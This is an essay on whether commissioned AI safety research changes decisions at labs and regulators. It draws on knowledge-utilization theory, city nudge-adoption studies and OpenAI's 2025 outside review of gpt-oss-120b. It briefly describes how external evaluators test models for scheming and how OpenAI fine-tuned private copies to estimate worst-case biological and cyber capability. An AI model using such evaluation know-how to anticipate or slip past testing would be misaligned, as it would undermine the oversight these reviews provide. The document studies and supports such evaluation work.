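# Why commissioned AI safety research does or does not change decisions at labs and regulators

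## What it means for commissioned research to be used

AI safety research, which studies the risks of artificial intelligence, is commissioned when a decision-maker or funder asks for it, pays for it or makes it possible by granting access. A company preparing to release a new model may ask outside specialists to test whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. A government may ask a panel of academics what a law on AI should contain, and a foundation may pay for a study of which risks deserve its grants. In-house work also counts, such as a company's own safety team testing a model for the managers who will release it. The research does not always change what these people do, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did.

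Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone commissioned work on AI. As the US government spent more on social science, people began to ask whether anyone was using the results, and a field called "knowledge utilization" formed around the question. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviews the field's findings. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who had worked for years with federal agencies, was the field's central figure, and most of its vocabulary comes from her or from people who built on her work. In that vocabulary, "use" covers both a minister who reads a report and reverses a policy and one who cites the report against an opponent. "Uptake" is narrower and means a change in a decision that would not have happened, or not in that form, without the research.

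### Labs, evaluators, institutes and funders

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. A lab is the decision owner for its own models, meaning it has the authority to release, withhold or withdraw them. The decision owner for a law is a legislature or a governor, and the decision owner for a grant is the foundation that pays for it.

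External evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. METR studies how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and SecureBio works on biological risks. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, done before the lab releases a model. In a survey answer published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. It named as testing partners METR, Apollo Research, the private firm Pattern Labs, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called the AI Safety Institute.

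Funders include foundations, individual donors and governments, and the sums have grown large. METR reported in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Some open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have a "model card" instead. A frontier safety policy is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

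### Access in place of money

Research can count as commissioned even when no money changes hands. METR, for example, does research for AI labs in exchange for access to their models and a large supply of free tokens, the units of text in which labs bill their customers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from people who work at the leading ones. The European AI Office, an EU body, does pay METR, under a contract to help with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

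Access shapes research at least as much as a fee would. METR's staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4 while they were still part of another organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to an account of those tests quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, ARC would still have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) before anyone could judge the launched model reliably. Both depended on what OpenAI chose to hand over. METR's *Why donate?* defends the organisation's refusal of company money on the ground that independent funding lets it follow the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. That seems right, but a lab that pays nothing can still decide which model the evaluators see and when.

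Labs also open their models to outside researchers who choose their own questions. Under OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, safety researchers could apply to work with the company's next models before release and develop new tests. This is commissioned research only in the weak sense that it required the lab's permission.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The usual three-way division of research use began with Weiss, and Donald Pelz (1978) and Janice Beyer and Harrison Trice (1982) developed it. The study protocol *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* outlines this history.

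Research is used instrumentally when it directly shapes a specific decision. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) sets a strict condition for this: the study must lead people to particular decisions that they would not otherwise have made. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used...*, a paper on global health organisations, also requires that an observer be able to trace the decision back to a specific piece of research.

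Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem without determining any one decision. Weiss argued in 1977 that officials turn to research less for solutions than "to orient themselves to problems", a process she called enlightenment. Landry and colleagues define conceptual use as bringing new ideas and interpretations without changing what people decide, whereas *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing research impact, allows that a new understanding may later influence policy indirectly. The second definition is closer to Weiss's idea that research gradually enters official thinking over years and changes which options officials consider. Oversimplified and mistaken findings spread in the same way, and she warned that the result might be "endarkenment".

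In symbolic use, people cite research to defend a position they already hold or attack an opposing one. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, distinguishes using findings to substantiate a claim from using research to legitimise the policy-makers themselves. For the second, they need only point out that they commissioned a study or run a research unit, which makes them seem to decide on rational grounds. Boswell studied immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission and judged that most research use there was probably symbolic, though she thought more technical fields might differ. Symbolic use can still have consequences because, according to the National Research Council, when politicians argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore or leave unchallenged.

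Sources define "tactical" use differently. William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats tactical, political and symbolic use as the same thing, while the National Research Council treats gathering information merely to delay action as a separate category. The term is most useful in a narrow sense that goes back to Weiss. *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies*, a Ugandan case study, summarizes her tactical model as decision-makers invoking research to delay a decision or deflect criticism. Tactical use is then a form of symbolic use in which someone points to the fact that research is under way and makes no use of its findings, which may not exist yet.

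An invented case shows how one report can serve all three purposes. A lab plans to release a model on 1 June and asks outside evaluators to test the filter that blocks questions about weapons. On 10 May they report that the filter works in English but fails in four out of ten attempts in Swahili. The lab's head of release reads the report, postpones the launch by two weeks and tells the engineers to repair the filter. This is instrumental use. A civil servant who drafts guidance on testing had always assumed that a filter either works or doesn't. After reading the report, she starts to ask for whom it works, and a year later she asks companies, in her guidance, for results by language. This is conceptual use. A lobbyist quotes the report at a hearing as proof that companies find and fix their own faults. His use is symbolic, because he has opposed the AI bill under discussion since the winter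 and would have done so without the report. Tactical use doesn't require anyone to read the report. In April, when testing had barely begun, the lab's press officer could have answered a journalist's question about weapons by saying that independent experts were looking into it.

A research team whose method appears on the William T. Grant Foundation's site would sort the three readers the same way. When someone brought up research in a meeting, the team asked whether the speaker was using it to argue for a way of understanding an issue, to argue for an action, or to support a decision already made. This rule is harder to apply to a real lobbyist than to an invented one, because the observer has to find out when he made up his mind.

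### Weiss's seven meanings

The three uses condense a list of seven models that Weiss published in 1979, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Two are broadly instrumental. In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application, simply because the knowledge exists; Weiss thought this rare in the social sciences. In the problem-solving model, people who agree on a goal lack some piece of information and get it from research. The enlightenment model corresponds to conceptual use, and the political and tactical models to symbolic use. The remaining two fit none of the three categories well. In the interactive model, researchers are one of many groups, including journalists, planners, aides and interest groups, that try to make sense of a problem together. In the last model, research is part of a society's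 intellectual life, and the same intellectual fashions influence researchers, funders and policymakers.

Commissioned research belongs to the problem-solving model, and Weiss considered the usual hopes for it "wildly optimistic". She wrote that a study occasionally affected a decision directly, but usually a minor and narrow one. For research to have a direct effect, many conditions had to hold at once. There had to be a well-defined decision and people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it. The issue had to depend at least partly on information, and someone had to have identified the information needed. The research then had to provide it in terms that matched the choice at hand, with findings that were unambiguous, well supported and powerful. The findings also had to reach the decision-makers while they were still considering the question, in a form they could understand,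 and without conflicting with strong political interests.

A lab's decision to release a model meets the early conditions on this list better than most public policy does. The National Research Council observes that hardly any single decision-maker in government has the independent power to apply research. At a lab, one company makes the decision, and testing can at least partly show whether a safeguard holds. The later conditions are harder to meet, because tests can be inconclusive, as ARC's work on GPT-4 was, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep to a launch date.

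The National Research Council also lists "imposed use", in which a rule requires people to apply research. For example, a government might tie agencies' budgets to whether they have adopted evidence-based programmes. A frontier safety policy is roughly this sort of rule, which a lab writes for itself, because it sets out in advance what the lab should do given a particular test result.

### A ladder of stages

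Other scholars have treated use as a matter of degree. Knott and Wildavsky (1980) proposed a scale that starts when a decision-maker receives the research and ends with its effects in the world. Landry and colleagues shortened the scale to six stages and used it in a questionnaire that asked Canadian social scientists what became of their own research. The right-hand column below applies each stage to the testing of an AI model.

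| Stage | What the researcher reports | What it might look like at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | I sent my results to the people concerned | Evaluators deliver their report |
| Cognition | They read and understood it | Safety staff can explain the finding |
| Reference | They cited it in their own reports or plans | The system card mentions the test |
| Effort | They tried to adopt the results | The safety team argues for a delay, and may lose |
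| Influence | The results influenced a choice or decision | The head of release postpones the launch |
| Application | The results gave rise to applications and extensions | The lab runs the same test on every later model |

The ladder describes partial success well. An evaluator whose report set off a serious internal argument has got further than one whose report nobody opened, even if both models shipped on schedule. But Landry and colleagues assume that each stage builds on the one below, and a company can skip a stage by acting on a finding without citing it. People can even use research without knowing it, as in the William T. Grant Foundation's example of a school district that adopts a curriculum unaware of the research behind it. And the researchers who fill in such a questionnaire are often poorly placed to know how others reached their decision.

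### How to tell whether research changed a decision

Uptake corresponds to the rung of influence, and three kinds of evidence bear on it. One is the order of events. The finding has to reach the decision owner before the decision is settled, which can be well before it is announced. An assessor therefore needs to know what the owner meant to do before the research arrived, as well as what the researchers found and what the owner did afterwards.

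Another sign that research was used is a documented link between a particular finding and a particular change. This might be a memo that cites the finding as a reason, a draft that someone revised after reading it, or a fix for the exact fault the evaluators described. Records made at the time are better evidence than later recollections. The William T. Grant Foundation notes that research blends with everything else that reaches a policymaker, which makes it difficult to isolate what determined a decision. The National Research Council doubts that users themselves can draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used what they knew.

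The third is an estimate of what would have happened without the research. In *The utilisation of health research in policy-making*, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization, Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues ask whether the policy would have changed anyway. Nobody can observe the answer, but earlier plans and the behaviour of similar organisations that did not have the research give some indication of it. Other pressures on the decision also matter, such as a new law, a press scandal or an internal test with the same result.

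In the invented case, all three indicate uptake if the launch date was firm until 10 May, the order to repair the filter cites the evaluators' report, and nobody else had tested the filter in Swahili. Suppose instead that the lab's own engineers had found the fault in April and had already booked two weeks in June to fix it. The public would see the same report, followed by the same delay and repair, and the head of release could even thank the evaluators sincerely. But there would be no uptake, so a decision that agrees with a report is weak evidence that the report caused it.

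A citation is also weak evidence, and Boswell gives a reason to think it can mislead. Governments have a strong motive to publicise research that supports their case or makes them look credible. When research has changed a policy, they gain little by mentioning it and may prefer not to. If labs behave similarly, their thanks to outside testers will be a poor guide to which tests mattered. OpenAI said in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that outside results inform its review of models and that it reports them in system cards "where possible and relevant". The first claim describes instrumental use, but the qualifier in the second lets the lab choose what to publish.

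Labs give similarly mixed purposes for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming safety claims, guarding against blind spots and fostering trust, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes the tests as additional evidence for claims. Searching for blind spots is pointless unless the lab is prepared to act on the findings. Confirming claims and fostering trust are closer to what Boswell calls substantiating and legitimising, and a lab can do both without changing any of its plans.

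Favourable results are especially hard to interpret. If the evaluators had found nothing wrong with the filter and the lab had launched on 1 June as planned, no decision would have changed, so by definition there would have been no uptake. But the lab might have been ready to delay if the result had been bad, and nobody could tell it from a lab that meant to launch whatever the evaluators found. Cases where the findings conflict with the owner's plan are much more informative, especially if acting on the findings requires some sacrifice.

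Conceptual use is harder to establish by this test than instrumental use. The example of the civil servant would probably fail it. Her guidance changed a year after the report came out, and by then she had read other reports and talked to other testers. She may not remember which of them first made her ask about languages.

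## What predicts the use of research in government: the measured evidence

Weiss's conditions for direct use came from long experience with federal agencies, but for decades nobody could say how much each one mattered. Measuring this requires tracking what became of many similar pieces of research, including those that officials ignored. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) did this for 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services.

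### Trials the cities had joined themselves

The trials tested "nudges", which here means small changes to the letters, emails and text messages that a city sends its residents. In one trial, a city sent people with unpaid traffic fines either the usual letter or a simpler one, chosen at random, and compared how many in each group paid within three months. Across all the trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of about 15%.

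The conditions were better than most researchers can hope for. City staff helped design each trial, legal and communications teams gave input in advance, and BIT aimed to test only changes that the city could plausibly keep. BIT's advice was free, though the city paid for labour and materials. Afterwards BIT wrote up the results in a few non-technical pages and presented them to the people concerned, including city leaders. Some staff still remembered the results years later, and they were right in 14 of 15 cases.

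From March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting the departments. They asked whether each one still sent the message from its trial and, if so, requested a current copy. A trial counted as adopted if the department had used at least one of its nudges since. The cities adopted 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. If the cities had kept every nudge with a positive effect, they would have adopted 78%.

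| What the authors compared | Share of trials that cities adopted |
|---|---|
| Result of the trial | Zero or negative 25%; positive but not statistically significant 25%; positive and significant 30% |
| Size of the effect | Smallest third 17%; middle third 28%; largest third 38% |
| City population | Below the median 22%; above it 32% |
| Certificate as a "data-driven" city | Without 24%; with 30% |
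| City staff who had worked on the trial | All gone 19%; at least one still there 33% |
| The message itself | New for the trial 12% (6 of 52); already in use before it 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were barely more likely to keep a nudge that had produced a statistically significant improvement than one that had not. Nudges with larger effects were adopted more often, but in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance. The cities dropped two nudges that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. They did seem to use the results to choose between versions. When a trial had tested several versions and the city kept one, it kept the most effective in five cases out of six.

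DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model of an official who starts with a belief about how well a nudge works and shifts it towards the trial's result. The weight that the official gives to the result is

σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²),

where σ₀² is the variance of the earlier belief (large if the official was very unsure) and σₛ² is the sampling variance of the trial's estimate (large if the trial was imprecise). The fitted values put this weight at 0.13 for a trial of median precision. An official who had expected no effect and then saw a gain of 10 points would come away expecting 1.3. The number describes how cities behaved and not what anyone actually believed, and it is fragile. A version of the model in which officials give the trial no weight at all fits the data even better.

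### Inertia or cost

The last row of the table shows by far the largest difference. If a city had been sending reminders about utility bills for years and the trial only reworded them, the city usually kept the new wording. If BIT and the city had created the reminder for the trial, the city usually stopped sending it, whatever the trial's results. The gap was 55 percentage points, and it grew to 60 after controlling for everything else recorded, including the policy area and the seniority of the staff.

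The cost of postage can't be the main reason for the gap between old and new letters. Postage for an old letter is already in the budget, while a new one needs new money, but the gap was almost the same for emails and text messages, which cost next to nothing to send.

Departments that already wrote to residents might have been better run, which could explain the gap. But the gap remained when the paper compared trials within the same city, although only ten cities had trials of both kinds. Departments within a city could still differ, so the paper also counted the forms each department offered online and how often it updated them, as a rough measure of capacity. By this measure, BIT's partner departments looked much like their counterparts in similar cities. This check is weaker than the others, since departments with an existing message did post more forms. Officials might also have had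 more faith in changes to existing messages from the start. The paper considers the opposite more likely, because a new message takes more work to set up and a city would probably not bother without high hopes for it.

The study's preferred explanation is organisational inertia. A department first decides whether to send a letter, and then what it should say. Departments already send existing letters out of habit, but to keep sending a new one after the trial, somebody has to find staff and set up a process again. This explanation predicts two patterns, and both appear in the data. When cities dropped a new message, they sent nothing instead of returning to some other wording. When the message already existed, adoption rose from 45% for trials without a significant result to 90% for those with one. These percentages come from only 21 trials, but they indicate that officials used the evidence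 when they were going to write the letter anyway.

"Inertia" is still partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. The researchers surveyed staff regarding 25 trials that had worked but had not led to adoption, along with 45 officials from other cities. They asked how much each of seven things would help a city adopt a successful nudge. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of money and extra staff, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful. One official explained that evaluation was an extra on top of people's regular jobs, so unless a manager expected it, "it falls off their priority list".

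Experts did not expect these results. 118 people, mostly researchers but also government workers and staff of nudge units, made predictions before the results were public. Their forecast of the overall adoption rate, 32%, was close. However, they expected cities to adopt 47% of the nudges with significant positive results, while the actual figure was 30%, according to the short brief that DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) published under the same title. They expected an existing message to make a difference of 11 points. Government workers predicted 22 points, which was closer but still less than half the true figure. About a third of the forecasters had mentioned something like inertia in their own words, but they did not predict a larger gap than the others did.

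If cities had kept all the effective nudges, and the effects had lasted, the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The gain from the nudges they did keep was only 0.89 points.

The study also found a looser kind of influence. In 22% of cases, officials said after the trial that they had used similar wording elsewhere or had started running trials of their own. Here a significant result did seem to make influence more likely, while an existing message made no difference. This is close to conceptual use, and it suggests that counting only adopted letters misses some of research's influence. But the evidence comes only from what officials reported, and the study describes this analysis as exploratory.

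These cities had volunteered to run trials, and the decisions were small ones about letters, with the political obstacles already removed. Cities less interested in evidence would probably have adopted even less. It is unclear whether companies do better. The forecasters thought so, but DellaVigna and colleagues know of no full record of what firms do with their experiments, and they doubt that firms would let researchers see one. The few studies they list have mixed results. A US car rental firm experimented with prices that varied by the age of the car, and none of its ten sites adopted them. In Pakistan, 14% of 132 football makers adopted a more efficient technique after learning of it. Textile plants in India were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier.

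### Telling mayors what research has found

An adoption rate can't show what cities would have done without the research. Some of the 20 might have rewritten their letters anyway. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring uptake in the strict sense, because the researchers withheld the research from a random control group. They ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association of local governments.

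The larger experiment took place at the association's 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers randomly selected 881 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite another 937. An experienced local instructor went through studies showing that such letters work, and the mayors who came took home a short printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

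Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they may already have been keener than the others. The researchers therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and scaled up the difference to account for those who didn't attend. They estimate that attending raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32% in the control group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

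Nearly a third of the municipalities in the control group sent reminder letters without any session. Anyone who looked only at the mayors who attended a session would have credited the research with many letters that municipalities would have sent anyway.

The session also changed beliefs. Mayors who had attended, and their tax officials, later gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about a fifth closer to the research. Even so, Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors had never thought of reminder letters, or that a bare recommendation would have worked as well. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, mayors trusted the host organisation, and Brazilian mayors have wide personal authority over municipal policy. The researchers warn that a change of mind might not lead so easily to costlier or more sensitive policies.

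DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed these data to test whether their main finding held in Brazil. They estimate that the session persuaded about 42% of attending mayors to use all the recommended wording if their municipalities already sent a letter, compared with 3% if they did not. The estimate is imprecise, and another model explains the data equally well. They also cite Kremer and colleagues (2019), who found that development projects funded by the US aid agency USAID were about three times as likely to reach wide adoption if they used existing distribution networks, although those networks may also have been cheaper.

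In the smaller experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 officials, most of them mayors, responded to studies of early childhood programmes. The officials received tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their beliefs towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

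The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was much too small. If an ideal learner gives a study weight w and their earlier belief weight 1 − w, then under simple assumptions w/(1 − w) should grow in proportion to the study's sample size. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times the sample of one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as high. So decision-makers can be curious about research and willing to learn from it, and still misjudge how much a particular result should count.

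### What people say about their own use of research

Most other researchers in the field question people instead of observing them. Amara, Ouimet and Landry surveyed 833 officials in Canadian government agencies for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (2004). They found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant part in the officials' work at the same time. Use differed greatly between policy domains, and the factors associated with more use of one kind were not the same as those for another. The factors that lead officials to cite a study may therefore not be the ones that lead them to act on it.

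An older survey suggests that reports of instrumental use can make research seem more influential than it was. In the 1970s the psychologist Nathan Caplan and colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed 204 senior officials of the US federal government. The officials could name many times they had used social science, but most of the instrumental use they described concerned minor administrative matters. Weiss had the same impression of commissioned studies. A count of uses therefore means little unless researchers also record how much was at stake in each.

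*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence...* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) counted how many of 145 studies, from more than 59 countries, mentioned each barrier or aid to using research. Poor access to research was the barrier mentioned most often (63 studies), followed by unclear, irrelevant or unreliable research (54) and bad timing or lack of opportunity (42). Among the aids, 65 studies mentioned good access and 49 mentioned collaboration between researchers and policymakers. Hardly any mentioned laws or guidelines that require officials to use evidence.

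These totals show which factors people talk about, not how much each one matters. Oliver and colleagues say they did not weight the factors or grade the quality of the studies. Of the 145 studies, 109 included people's perceptions in their findings, while only 14 drew on documentary proof of use and 11 on direct observation. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and when a study questioned both researchers and officials, the researchers were often in the majority. The literature therefore leans towards researchers' views of why officials don't listen to them.

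The cities in the US trials had nearly everything recommended in this list, including close collaboration, relevant results and a short, clear report, but they still dropped almost three-quarters of the nudges. Good access and good relations weren't enough in these trials, though they probably are necessary much of the time, since an official can't act on a report that never arrives.

The 2002 review by Innvær and others, which Oliver and colleagues were updating, listed agreement with current policy among the main factors that helped research get used. Research used in this way may not have changed any decision.

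### Counting citations

Citations in policy documents can be used to measure the use of research without relying on self-reports. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database that records which policy documents cite which research. Only 7.7% cited any scholarly work. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for documents from think tanks.

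These figures count citations, so the more than sixfold gap between think tanks and governments may overstate the difference in how often they use research. Governments publish many routine documents that don't need citations, and Murat and colleagues point out that officials may consult research without naming it in the final text. The software finds a reference by matching it to a registry of scholarly publications, so it also tends to miss work that lacks a standard identifier, as well as references in languages such as Japanese and Chinese. Much AI safety research appears as web pages, system cards and company reports, and this sort of count would miss a good deal of it.

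Even a perfect count would measure only the rung that Landry and colleagues call reference, and not whether any decision changed.

### When the customer controls the research

In most of this work, the researchers' independence was not in doubt. Commissioned research raises a further problem, because the organisation that has to act on the findings may also influence what they are and who reads them.

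*Evaluation under contract* (2014), by the GV314 Group of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed academics who had carried out research for the British government about pressure from the officials who paid for it. Many said that officials had tried to steer their work towards politically helpful results. A customer can do that without altering the data, by choosing the research questions and asking for changes to the draft. This evidence is self-reported too, and academics have reasons to present themselves as resisting pressure. But unlike most outsiders, they were present when officials discussed the drafts.

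Political pressure can also delay publication after research is finished. *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry by the retired appeal judge Stephen Sedley for the charity Sense about Science, examined delays in publishing research that the UK government had commissioned. It followed disputes over late reports on politically sensitive subjects such as food banks and drugs policy. Sedley found cases in which political worries had held up publication. He also found that most departments had no proper register of the research they had paid for, and only four of 24 kept one in a standard form. Without a register, a department may not know what it has commissioned, and outsiders cannot request reports they do not know exist. Sedley recommended a public register and a firm commitment to prompt publication.

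A delay of a few months can cancel a report's effect, because after the vote on a policy, opponents can't use the report to stop it and supporters no longer need it. Delay also distorts the evidence on research use, because published reports are disproportionately those that suited whoever commissioned them.

### Six conditions to look for

Six conditions drawn from these studies might explain why an AI company or a regulator acted, or failed to act, on a piece of research. The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

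Timing means that a finding reaches the decision owner while the decision is still open. The best-known account of when that happens in politics is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window is the short period in which the three come together and a proposal can pass. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of a programme, and others follow a disaster or a change of government. Because windows are short, the proposals that succeed are mostly those that somebody had ready beforehand. Research that officials commission after a window opens will often arrive too late. A company's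 release date limits when research can be used in a similar way, except that the company sets the date and can move it.

Decision ownership means that the people who receive the finding have the authority to act on it. The Brazilian mayors had this authority, and the US officials who put priority from decision-makers at the top of their list were in effect describing its absence. In the city trials, having a department head or other senior person on the project made no clear difference to adoption, so the trials support this condition less than one might expect. Authority may do little good if the person who holds it is focused on other things by the time the result arrives.

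A finding fits an existing routine when acting on it only changes something the organisation already does. Of the six conditions, this one has the strongest measured support. At a lab, a test whose result goes into the review before every release resembles the reworded letter. A recommendation to set up a new team or kind of monitoring resembles the letter that nobody had sent before, and it may be dropped even if the result behind it is very alarming.

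Intermediaries are people or organisations that bring research findings to decision owners in usable form. BIT did this for the cities, and the association of municipalities did it for the mayors. Neither study compared cases with and without such help, so we don't know how much of the effect was due to it. Oliver and colleagues found eleven studies of "knowledge brokers", whose job this is, but the evidence that they help is mainly participants' own reports. The closest thing to a measurement is that adoption was higher in cities that still employed someone who had worked on the trial, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

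The experiments provide almost no evidence on how uptake depends on what the decision owner has to give up in order to act, whether money, time or a public position, because their designers deliberately chose inexpensive and uncontroversial measures. DellaVigna and colleagues showed that postage did not explain whether a government adopted a letter, but that result does not indicate what happens when acting on a finding means postponing a product worth billions. Uptake is probably rarer when the decision owner has to give up a lot, but also easier to recognise.

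Control over scope and publication lets a decision owner choose the question, limit what researchers may examine, and decide who sees the findings and when. This control can help or hinder the use of research. BIT let cities help choose what to test so that they could use the answer, and a decision owner who has picked the question is more likely to find the result relevant. But an owner can also leave out the question with the most awkward answer, or hold back a report until the decision has been made. To tell whether control was used to help or hinder, an outsider needs to know what the researchers first proposed to study and the date they submitted their report, and often only the decision owner can release this information.

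## Outside review of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it published an itemised account of the advice outside experts had given on its safety testing. Such records are rare, and readers can compare this one with an account published by METR, one of the reviewers. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can train it further, and OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw access if people misuse it. Before the release, the company therefore tried to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do with the model. It asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review its method.

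In 2024 labs barely used outside evaluators, according to the blog AI Lab Watch. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety assumed it routinely saw models before release. The blog identified only one recent case of a lab sharing a model before release. Google DeepMind had given access to outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, but they had to test the model with its safety training in place and could not fine-tune it. This criticism was out of date by 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of scheming, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and it let several of the testers read the model's written reasoning.

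### What OpenAI asked the reviewers to do

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a level of dangerous capability called "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for this danger by training experimental copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity and then testing them. The company kept these copies private.

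OpenAI said it asked outsiders to criticise its method, rather than run their own version of the experiment, because few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment and skills to do so. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training and tests, and they could question the authors in a one-hour session. The results they saw came from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. Their advice then informed the experiments OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b.

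OpenAI gave reviewers narrow guidelines. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern either extra tests or better "elicitation" (getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities). It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version also invited advice on mitigations (measures to reduce the risk), but OpenAI removed that invitation from the final version. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed.

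A time limit makes some sense, because a team preparing a launch can't use advice that takes a year to carry out. But this one also protected the launch schedule, because a recommendation that needed two months of work would have been out of scope, however serious the problem was.

### Two tallies that don't match

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

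METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but the adopted items in METR's own table add up to eight. That table gives figures for urgent items and for all items, and the middle column and totals below are calculated from them.

| Type of advice from METR | Urgent items adopted | Other items adopted | All items adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
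| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

The difference between eight and nine probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI counts this as adopted, while METR considers it only partly addressed.

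The numbers of urgent items are harder to explain. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six would give 11, and OpenAI reports 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping advice and counted an item as urgent because another reviewer marked it urgent when METR had not. Neither organisation explains the discrepancy, and the model card doesn't say which reviewer made which recommendation. The mismatch is small, but it prevents outsiders from verifying the figure of 9 out of 12.

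OpenAI did not act on 11 recommendations, and the model card gives reasons for only three of them, all urgent. METR says that OpenAI explained its refusals to the reviewers, but the reasons for the other eight are not public.

OpenAI acted on half of the advice, a higher rate than the 27% of trials that US cities adopted, but it had excluded in advance anything it couldn't do in 14 business days. Urgency predicted adoption better than the type of advice did. In METR's table, OpenAI took most of the advice on elicitation, which was about improving its existing experiments, and only a third of the advice on adding tests. This resembles the pattern in the cities, where people found it easier to adjust something they were already doing than to add something new. But most of the adopted elicitation advice was urgent. Among the items that METR had not marked as urgent, OpenAI adopted one of three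 on elicitation and one of five on extra tests, too few items to show a difference.

### What changed in the testing

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find mistakes in written laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model, which was close to the High level, had outscored human experts on every one of four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify the model as High.

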